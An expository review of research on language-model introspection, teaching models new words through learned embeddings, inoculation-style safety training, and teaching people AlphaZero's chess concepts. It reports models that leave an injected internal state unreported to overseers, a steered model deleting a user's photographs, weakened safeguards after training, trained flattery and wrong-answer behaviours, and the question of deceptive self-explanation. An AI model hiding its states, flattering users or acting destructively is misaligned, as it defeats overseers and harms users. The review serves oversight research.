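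During injected trials, the team reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When the team began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the same reset lowered the model's success at naming the concept only from 58 to 46 percent. Detection and naming therefore depend on largely separate parts of the network, which adds a different kind of evidence for Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

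The default "no" also helps explain the lack of false alarms. Before it is trained as an assistant, Gemma answers yes about 40 percent of the time, whether or not researchers have injected a concept. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released a copy of the model from each stage of training. Reliable detection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

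In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task with exact answers. They marked ten positions in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which position they had changed. They scored only the model's first output, so it couldn't use its own answer as a clue. For concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Random vectors of the same size didn't produce this accuracy, and neither did putting the concept's name in the text.

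Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text. Zou and colleagues found that 32 of them influenced whether the model reported a change, and that one or two others helped select the position. When the team combined the 32 heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the position-selecting heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the second position. This is strong evidence that the changed activation causes the report through a route inside the network.

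The route may carry only simple information, however. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered. Early in the model's training, a linear probe could find the sentence 98 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. Even before training, the probe was right 37 percent of the time (chance is about 11 percent). Any strong disturbance seems to leave an obvious trace of its location, and a model that learns to report this location hasn't necessarily learned to report which concept was placed in its activations.

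### A state that affects choices but goes unreported

The models discussed so far each pass at least one test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found that none could tell whether the researchers had altered its activations. Their reports scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the two models with the most carefully adjusted injections, a probe detected the change 75 and 96 percent of the time. Zou and colleagues' models were just as small, so model size probably explains only part of the contrast with the other studies. Zou and colleagues had also chosen the layer, strength and concepts that worked best.

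In a second study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), the injected state also changed what the models did. Other researchers had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while they did a neutral task, then asked the models whether the change was pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing.

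Injecting the vector also alters the model's answer to the task, and the model might guess its state from that answer. Ferrara therefore asked the same question again with the altered answer in view but without injecting the vector. The model's reports count as evidence that it can report the state itself only if they go beyond what it reports in this text-only control.

| Test of the pain direction | Result |
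|---|---|
| Qwen 32B names pain after the injection | 0 of 2,880 trials |
| Llama 8B names pain, in its best condition | 4 of 120 trials (3 of 120 from the text alone) |
| A probe tells pain from sadness, all models | 98 to 100% correct |
| Qwen 32B deletes a user's photographs instead of turning on a lamp | 80 to 83% of trials (16 to 29% with the sadness direction) |

Keeping the vector on during the question made little difference at the strength the original researchers had used, and no model named pain in more than 1.9 percent of trials. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain 38 percent of the time. But it did so equally often when judging the tone of a neutral passage written by someone else, so the vector was affecting its answers about emotion in general.

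"Pain" may not be the best word for this direction. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending in "I feel", the direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but none for physical pain. The label could fit as loosely as "animal" fitted the image classifier's dimension, and a model might then have good reason not to choose it. But a loose label can't explain why the unmodified Qwen 32B reported no change all 17,640 times.

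Although Ferrara had put the direction in the model's activations, it affected the model's choices and so behaved like an internal concept. If an overseer began a naming exchange by asking the model what it was representing, the model would never mention this state. The overseer would first have to find it through a probe or the model's behavior, and then ask about it specifically. Even then, the model might not report it, since the models didn't choose "pain" when it was among the options.

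### Training models to report more

Models can sometimes report more than they normally do. Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction associated with refusal. Detection and naming both improved, but there were some false alarms. They also used 400 concepts to train a single vector, which they added to Gemma's activations at all times. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points and correct naming by 55, with no false alarms.

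In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models directly on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Before training, their best model detected only 8 percent of injections. The two studies used different methods and concepts, so the table is only a rough comparison.

| Model | Reports an injection | Names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, unmodified | 11% | 5% | 0% |
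| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to report | 95.5% | 71% | 0% |

This skill extends to new concepts, but only if their vectors resemble those used in training. When Rivera and Africa built vectors by other methods, detection rates were at least 64 percent for vectors pointing in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, and below 10 percent for the rest. In Ferrara's pain study, models with small trained additions reported the right state in every new task, but correctly named new directions only 0 to 6 percent of the time. They called many "nothing" and gave others the names of similar states from training. Ferrara used far fewer concepts than Rivera and Africa, which may explain some of the difference.

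Training can also seriously weaken a model's abilities and safeguards. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83 to 13 percent after training. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 percent of harmful requests after training, up from 1 percent.

A model trained to report an internal state may also be right for the wrong reason. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the value of a single neuron. The reports were accurate on new text, but they often didn't change to match when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, because the models had learned to predict the value from other signals that usually go with it. Changing the internal state is meant to expose this failure for a word like "brask".

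Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also replacing values during training and teaching the model to report the new values. The improvement carried over to other positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training. If the same is true of concepts, each new word would need some training of its own.

Injected states are also artificial, and a model that can report them might still fail to report the states it produces by itself. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) therefore trained models to report natural states with checkable answers, such as which of its specialized subnetworks a model used most for a given word. The models learned to do this without losing other abilities. But the answers are numbers or existing words, so the model never has to find a name for anything.

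### The model as an informant

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states, but only on certain tasks under favorable conditions, and not reliably. Much of the evidence comes from small models or models from 2025. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the Claude models Lindsey tested, so newer models may well do better.

The harder problem for naming is that nearly all the injected concepts started as words or descriptions people already had. A model that says "bread" has recovered the researcher's word, which is different from finding a word for something that has none. Lindsey's trials with random vectors and reversed concept vectors come closest to testing whether a model can do that. Opus 4.1 sometimes detected these vectors and then offered words such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible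 pattern. Lindsey suspects it made them up. An overseer who asks about an unnamed concept should therefore expect a fluent answer whether or not the model can identify the concept.

An overseer's prompt can also cause false reports. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B detected earlier injections with 75 percent accuracy under its best prompt. When the prompt included a document supporting the idea that models can introspect, accuracy fell to 38 percent, largely because the model reported an injection in 97 percent of trials without one.

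Before relying on a model's answers, an overseer could measure how accurately it names injected concepts. The overseer could inject known concepts, mix in trials with no injection, ask about each trial in the exact wording planned for the real question, and count the hits, wrong names and false alarms. If the model often says "apple" when the injected concept is "bread", the overseer should treat its name for an unknown concept as a guess. Good results would justify taking its suggestions more seriously, but the overseer would still have to test each new word against near misses and changes to the activations.

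## What happens when researchers teach a model a new word?

In nearly all the injection experiments, the right answer was a word the model and the researchers already had. Neologism learning instead starts with a token that has no meaning yet for either. Researchers add the token to the model's vocabulary, teach it to the model through examples, and then ask the model what it means. Hewitt and colleagues proposed the method in their argument for new words, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then tested it in depth in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

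### Adding one word to a frozen model

Before a model's first layer processes a text, the model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called an embedding. Neologism learning adds one entry to this table and changes nothing else. Researchers go through five steps:

1. Freeze all the model's existing numbers.
2. Add an embedding for the new word, copied from an unrelated word such as "single".
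3. Collect questions, each with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't (usually the model's normal answer).
4. Add a request that uses the new word to each question, such as "Give me a ~foo answer."
5. Adjust the new embedding until the model favors the answers that show the concept.

One of the words stood for references to islands. In one training example, someone asks how to get promoted and requests a "~foo" answer. The answer that shows the concept compares the person's situation to being "surrounded by water with no way to get to the promotion mainland". Nothing in the example states that the word has to do with islands. People write the word as "~foo" for their own convenience, but the model receives only the embedding.

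If *x* is the question with its request, *y*⁺ the answer that shows the concept and *y*⁻ the other answer, training looks for

*e*\* = the embedding with the lowest average loss *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻) over all the examples

The simplest loss measures how improbable the model finds *y*⁺. Hewitt and colleagues got better results with one that also uses *y*⁻:

*L* = −log σ(β(*a* − *b*)) − log σ(β*a*)

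*a* is how much training has raised the log-probability of *y*⁺, *b* is the same for *y*⁻, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term falls as *y*⁺ becomes more likely relative to *y*⁻. That can happen even if both answers become less likely, as long as the log-probability of *y*⁻ drops more, so the loss includes a second term that falls as *y*⁺ itself becomes more likely. Before training, *a* and *b* are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. With β = 0.2, raising the log-probability of *y*⁺ by 10 and lowering that of *y*⁻ by 5 reduces the loss to 0.18.

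The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. People can also use the word in their own sentences, unlike a "soft prompt", which is a set of trained vectors that researchers attach to the front of every input.

### How well the words worked

Hewitt and colleagues tested seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. A stronger model followed English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible" to write the training answers to 700 questions. The team then tried each new word on 100 other questions and calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers the word closed.

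| Concept (measure) | Normal answers | Training answers | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short text (words) | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% |
| Flattery (rating, 1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal (rating, 1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
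| Wrong answer (rating, 1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average was 92 percent. Long text was the one clear failure. The new word made answers 268 words longer on average, whereas the training answers were 734 words longer. The average fell to 70 percent with the simpler loss, which ignores the contrasting answers (*y*⁻), so those answers helped.

The team also drew five concepts at random from the steering benchmark AxBench: islands and places, forms of the word "write", payments, streaming, and images. A judge model scored each answer on how well it showed the concept, how fluent it was, and whether it followed the instruction, and the researchers combined these into a score from 0 to 2. Answers scored 1.54 to 1.91 with the new words, 1.72 to 1.92 with English descriptions of the concepts, and at most 0.4 with neither.

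Words that Gemma was trained on in only one sentence pattern were less reliable in others. For a set of five concepts, the words closed 101 percent of the gap in the trained wording, 75 percent across several wordings of the request, and 52 percent when a request combined two new words. Training for about ten times as many steps on more varied sentences, including negated ones, raised the result across several wordings to 96 percent and the result for combined words to 76 percent.

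For concepts this simple, however, a new word may offer little that English doesn't. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B with one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The word for short answers closed 95.5 percent of the gap, and the English instruction used to produce the training data closed 94.8 percent. For answers suited to children, the word closed 69 percent and the English instruction 86 percent. The new words beat LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's layers, even though LoRA adjusted 3.4 million numbers and each word only 4,096. Park and colleagues caution that they didn't look for the best LoRA settings, and their LoRA models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the output limit.

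Larger models can also learn a word without training. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in the prompt, Gemma closed 46 percent of the gap on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96 percent.

### Three words at once

A more demanding experiment included a concept that English has no word for. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, for concepts they called "short" (short answers), "numerical" (answers with many numbers) and "likely" (answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger model, Gemini). The concepts conflict, since a shorter answer usually has fewer numbers. An answer that fit several concepts also served as an example of their combination.

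The alternative was to put five training examples in the prompt. The scores below are the harmonic mean of the success rates for each requested quality, which stays low if any one rate is low.

| Requested | Examples in the prompt | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 92% | 74% |
| Numerical | 98% | 97% |
| Likely | 28% | 67% |
| Short and numerical | 57% | 55% |
| Short and likely | 70% | 70% |
| Numerical and likely | 20% | 37% |
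| All three | 39% | 48% |

Ordinary examples did better than the new words on "short" and slightly better on "numerical" and on the two together. A reader can easily see that five examples are short, but can't easily tell from them what Gemini assigns a high probability to. The new words therefore helped most with the concept that was hardest to convey in other ways.

It's less clear what the model took "likely" to mean. Hewitt and colleagues think it learned part of the concept from short answers that were also likely. They argue the word didn't simply mean "short", because only 4 percent of answers were short when they asked for "numerical" and "likely" together. But only 24 percent of those answers were likely, compared with 67 percent when they asked for "likely" alone, so the word may still have made answers likely largely by making them short.

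### Asking the model what the word means

Gemma could sometimes describe the new words, even though nobody had trained it on descriptions of them. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. For example, when asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma described it as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

Such a description could be a confabulation, so the team checked it with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way as they did with the new word. For example, if Gemma gives "unrivaled" as a synonym for the flattery word, the team asks it for "an unrivaled answer" and rates how flattering the answer is.

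To get longer descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma four questions about each word, each worded three ways. They wrote the first few words of every reply so that Gemma had to attempt an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned the replies into a single instruction. These instructions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, ranging from 32 percent for frequent use of "like" to 127 percent for wrong answers. Gemma's first synonym closed 25 percent on average, and the best synonym closed 39 percent.

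The oddest synonym was "lack", which came up in an informal trial. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. The reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "absence" and "lack" among the synonyms. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never had the trained embedding, from 37 sentences to 4.

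Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they change a model's behavior in ways people wouldn't expect from their meaning. But "record", another of Gemma's synonyms for a single-sentence word, didn't change the length of answers. The claim that "lack" works only for machines is based on the researchers' own sense of English. They didn't ask people to write "a lack answer", and some might well have written a short one. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so the result on Gemini doesn't show that other companies' models would respond to the word.

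### How a description can work and still mislead

Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description changes one measured quality by the right amount, so a description of the wrong behavior can pass. The training answers for the wrong-answer word were factually wrong or badly flawed. Gemini used Gemma's replies to write an instruction to answer with a random word from a short list or a random string of characters. This made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the training answers, so the instruction passed easily. An overseer who relied on that instruction would expect gibberish and might not look for fluent answers that are false.

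A stricter test would compare the answers on several measures, including some that researchers did not train the word to change. Measuring fluency, for example, would have distinguished random characters from a plausible mistake.

Some of the descriptions may also come more from Gemini's observations than from Gemma's self-descriptions. When asked about the word for frequent use of "like", Gemma described simple, isolated thoughts, but used "like" constantly while doing so. Gemini's instruction mentioned the habit, which Hewitt and colleagues suspect it noticed in the replies. The same may have happened with the flattery word. Gemma called flattering answers "almost robotic" in one reply and playful in others, but it complimented the questioner throughout, and Gemini's resulting instruction to give warm compliments closed 100 percent of the gap. To find out how much Gemma's self-descriptions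 contribute, researchers could give Gemini only ordinary answers produced with the new word and see whether its instructions work equally well.

Gemma's synonyms suggest another source of error, which is the word whose embedding the researchers copied at the start.

| Concept | Starting word | Gemma's synonyms | Gap closed by the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 58% |
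| Frequent "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 5% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 33% |
| Wrong answer | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 24% |
| Long text | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | 24% |

For short text and frequent "like", the lists read like synonyms of the starting word and even include it. Gemma may have been describing what was left of the old meaning rather than the word's new effect. Leftover meaning can't explain all the descriptions, because "lengthy" has little to do with "accurate". Mistral also described Park and colleagues' word for child-friendly answers as "childlike" and "simple", even though they had started from "general". A simple check would be to train the same concept from several starting words and see whether the descriptions change.

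### Who chooses the concept, and who can use the word

Researchers choose the two sets of answers, and the new word stands for whatever distinguishes one set from the other. In most of these experiments they began with an English instruction, so the model learned a human concept under a new label. The method doesn't by itself find a distinction in the model's activations that needs a name.

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues tried to create a word for a model's own sense of what makes an answer good. They had an earlier Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good. In response to one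 "extremely not" request, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe, saying it could be unsafe. The researchers had noticed that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, and the new word reflected this pattern even though it had not been trained on negated requests.

That is a modest example of people learning about a model through a new word. The difference in scores is small, though, and the researchers still chose what the model rated.

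The position paper also raises the hope that a model might use a new word in return, but the method as tested doesn't allow this. A model chooses each output token from its vocabulary, and Hewitt and colleagues excluded the new words from the options. Gemma could therefore follow a request for a "~foo" answer but couldn't use "~foo" in its own output.

Park and colleagues let Mistral output the new words but didn't train it to do so. When they asked what the new word for child-friendly answers meant, Mistral sometimes invented other words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". The researchers suggest that these were failed attempts to produce the new word, caused by the lack of training. That explanation is only a guess, but the result shows that making a word available isn't enough to get a model to use it.

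### Words learned from definitions

People often learn a word from a definition, without seeing examples of what it describes. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, taught Llama 3.1 8B new tokens this way. For "hallucinations", they had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs of definitions, replaced all 102 uses of the word with a new token, and adjusted the token's embedding until the frozen model predicted the paragraphs as well as possible.

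They then gave Llama 1,000 factual questions. Telling it not to generate the token reduced false answers from 28.7 to 21.9 percent, and telling it to generate the token raised them to 31.2 percent. But the first instruction also reduced correct answers, from 25.1 to 17.6 percent, because Llama declined to answer more often. Using the English word "hallucinations" instead of the token had much the same effect. The token seems to have conveyed the idea, but the model still couldn't identify which of its answers would be false.

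The new word helped more with a less familiar concept. In language teaching, "recasting" means repeating a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. When a pupil's answer contained an error, Llama recast it 62 percent of the time with the new word, but only 17 percent of the time with the English word, when it usually corrected the error openly instead. Putting all the definitions in the prompt raised recasting to 94 percent, but Llama also "corrected" 90 percent of the answers that had no mistakes, compared with 54 percent with the new word.

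Sastre and Rosá also tested how much information one embedding can hold. A token trained on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower let Llama answer questions about the tower, presumably by activating information already stored in the model. A token trained on a long article about an invented "Austral Tower" in Montevideo conveyed that this was a famous tower in Uruguay, but Llama made up names, dates and heights.

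Learning from definitions makes it easier for people to teach a model their concepts, since they no longer need examples of the behavior. It doesn't help with concepts people lack, because someone has to write the definitions.

A word can still help a model more than its definition does. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) asked open models to apply the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ. Naming the operation improved accuracy much more than describing it did. Naming its opposite, XNOR, didn't help. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had probably learned how to apply XOR from seeing the word used.

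Berthon and colleagues trained new tokens for skills in a similar way, using tasks that always needed the new skill but combined it with varied others. Tokens they had trained separately then worked together in one prompt. But when Park and colleagues used their two words together, the word for child-friendly answers closed only 23 percent of the gap. A vocabulary needs words that combine, and varied training seems to make this possible.

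### Learned words in safety training

In 2026, researchers began using new words to make it harder for users to trigger unwanted behavior. They built on inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training Claude Opus 4.6. When training data contains bad behavior along with useful skills, developers add an instruction asking for the bad behavior before that data. The model learns to associate the behavior with the instruction and shows it less when the instruction is absent. Because users can type the instruction too, the researchers replaced it with a new word, a token that users can't type because it exists only inside the developer's system.

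Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special token before hazardous sentences in biology texts while they continued a model's training. They then taught the model to give hazardous answers after the token and to refuse the same questions without it. Without the token, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on questions about hazardous biology fell from 79 to 18 percent, while its score on general biology, virology and non-technical subjects fell only from 80 to 74. Training the model only to refuse lowered its score on those other subjects to 48. The token helps the model separate dangerous questions from harmless ones, but Lee and colleagues deliberately did not train the model to produce it.

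In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the meaning of a new token by training it on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" context. They then trained the 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice while telling it that it was in that context. Outside the context, it gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further, and prompts similar to those used in training could bring the behavior back even without the token. The researchers see an advantage in the fact that developers can stop the model from producing the token, since a model that could write it might put itself into the quarantine context.

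Both methods train the whole model, and both keep the word one-way on purpose. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, instead froze the model and trained two sets of numbers for each word, one for reading it and one for producing it. They used pairs of answers with and without a trait, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, and asked several kinds of question about them:

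- What is the distinctive behavior in this answer? (The right reply is the new word.)
- Does this answer contain it?
- Which of these two answers contains more of it?
- Which change would remove it?

In a pilot study, they also trained words only on requests, as Hewitt and colleagues had. With these words, the model failed tests of recognizing or comparing the trait in 11 of 12 cases. A model can therefore learn to follow a word as an instruction without learning to identify the texts it describes. An overseer who wants to know which passages are "brask" needs the model to identify them.

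With the fuller training, the models recognized and compared traits correctly 93 to 100 percent of the time, except for harassment. Producing the word was harder. For the sports and finance words, accuracy on the naming question was 69 to 100 percent on Qwen3.6-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, but 44 to 65 percent on Gemma-4-31B.

The models' definitions were much worse than their use of the words. For the word for reckless sports advice, Qwen most often offered "imbalance", and "risky" and "careless" appeared a few times in 90 answers. Gemma most often offered "understand", "lied" and "succeed". OLMo offered "entity" and "object", which fits the suspicion about starting words, because Africa and Holmes had started from "thing" and OLMo's embedding had stayed close to it. Asking a model to sort new cases seems a better way for an overseer to find out what a word means to it than asking for a definition.

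Africa and Holmes taught the model a new word to make the trait harder to trigger. After training Qwen on reckless sports advice, they typed an English instruction asking for such advice. Qwen gave misaligned answers to 32 percent of general questions if its training had used an English label, but only 0.1 percent if its training had used the new word. The method failed for harassment and for agreeing with users' mistakes. The trait also remains in the model and returns if someone restores the word.

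Developers who use this method delete the word before release, so users and models don't end up sharing it, even though this work comes closest to two-way use. The work does show that a frozen model can learn to read a new word, recognize what it applies to and, less reliably, produce it. The concept still comes from the researchers' pairs. Researchers could move toward a word for something the model already distinguishes by asking the same kinds of question about contrasts in the model's own judgments, such as Gemma's ratings of its answers.

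## Can people learn a concept that so far only a model has?

In the neologism experiments, researchers chose the concept and the model learned a word for it. The best-known attempt to teach people a model's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and plays far better than any person, so it may have learned concepts that no player has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in its activations and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

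### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that a direction in the activations represents this concept. If the preferred line has more of the concept, they look for

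*v* = the vector with the smallest sum of absolute entries for which *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

Here *z*⁺ is the activation at one step of the preferred line, *z*⁻ is the activation at the same step of a worse line, and the dot scores the activation against the vector, as with the "calm" direction. If the preferred line avoids the concept, the inequality reverses.

Suppose activations had three entries. At the first step they are (4, 1, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) on the worse one. At the second step they are (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the preferred line higher at the first step, 4 to 1, but lower at the second, 2 to 3. The vector (1, 1, 0) scores it higher at both steps, 5 to 2 and 5 to 4. Keeping the sum small pushes unneeded entries to zero. A vector of all zeros would also satisfy the inequality, so in practice the search needs some margin.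 Comparing the preferred line with more of the worse ones rules out more vectors.

The advantage over the difference-of-averages method is that nobody has to name the concept first. To find advanced ideas, the team used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves.

Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 percent of the time in positions showing the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

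The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns from each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1 percent, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. But the filter relies on recorded human games, and a grandmaster might know an idea that seldom appears in them.

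### Testing four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
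|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percent, but the gain calculated from its counts is 9 points. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts once, these gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7, which is still unlikely to be luck alone.

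Without a control group, it is hard to tell what caused the gain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's lines may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and with four per concept, a random split can easily put the easier ones at the end.

The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then took the same final test. The team did run this comparison on the student network, which learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept. But the student trained on a concept also improved on random positions, so some of what it learned was general. The same may be true of the grandmasters. If half of their gain was general, a control group would score about 36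 percent on the final test, compared with 47 percent for players taught the concepts. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 310 puzzle attempts per group, or 26 players attempting 12 puzzles each, and few players are this strong. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

### Learning without a name

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters through examples, as chess coaches often do, and never labeled the concepts, so that they wouldn't need a common language. They argue that any description in ordinary words will make a new idea sound like an old one, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

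In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. This made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas, but their score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 after they studied the examples. The researchers describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, and admit that what the examples have in common isn't immediately clear.

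A grandmaster could find AlphaZero's move for a different reason, so a correct answer doesn't show which concept the player learned from the examples. Each player also received a different set of concepts, so nobody could check whether two people who studied the same examples would extend them to new positions in the same way. The study offers evidence on whether people can learn from a model's concepts, but it didn't produce a word for discussing one.

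*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) included the control group that the chess study lacked, but used a much simpler task. Its 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network of links that gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points. A learning program discovered this strategy after practicing on 1,000 networks.

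The researchers formed 30 populations of five generations each. In half of them, the first generation included three machine players. Participants in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, watched that player's moves, and then solved new networks. In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people used the strategy in every later generation. In the 15 human-only populations, one of 600 people discovered it.

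About 30 to 50 percent of the people in each later generation of the machine-led populations also described the strategy in writing, although nobody had described it to them. People can therefore learn a concept from a machine's behavior and then put it into words. This strategy was easy to put into words, since "accept losses early" is ordinary English. AlphaZero's concepts are harder to describe, even for the researchers who selected them.

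### A model that teaches

Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, go further and propose that the model should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a model helps a person understand it through a conversation with three features:

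- The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification or suggesting what to explore next.
- The conversation runs over many turns, so that either side can return to a point that remains unclear.
- The model keeps a picture of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses it to decide what to explain. The person builds up a picture of the model in turn.

The third feature distinguishes the proposal from asking a chatbot to explain itself. Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with help. Their imagined chess tutor would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce a new concept under a label such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles at the right level and answer questions. (The label would work like a neologism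 that the player also learns.)

Kim and colleagues' second proposal is "open-model surgery", in which researchers would switch off or amplify parts of a network while asking the model to explain what changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. They argue that this would put pressure on a deceptive model, because it would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence from its own internals.

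But models in the injection experiments often missed or misnamed changes to their activations, so a model that contradicts the evidence might be confabulating rather than deceiving. Researchers would first have to measure how well it reports changes when it has no reason to hide them.

### What people have learned from explanations so far

No published experiment seems to have taught people a machine's own concept through dialogue. Several recent studies test parts of the idea separately.

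Dialogue with a model can teach people things that other people already know. *StudentBench* (2026) measured how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, after AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring. The gains from AI tutoring were statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutoring.

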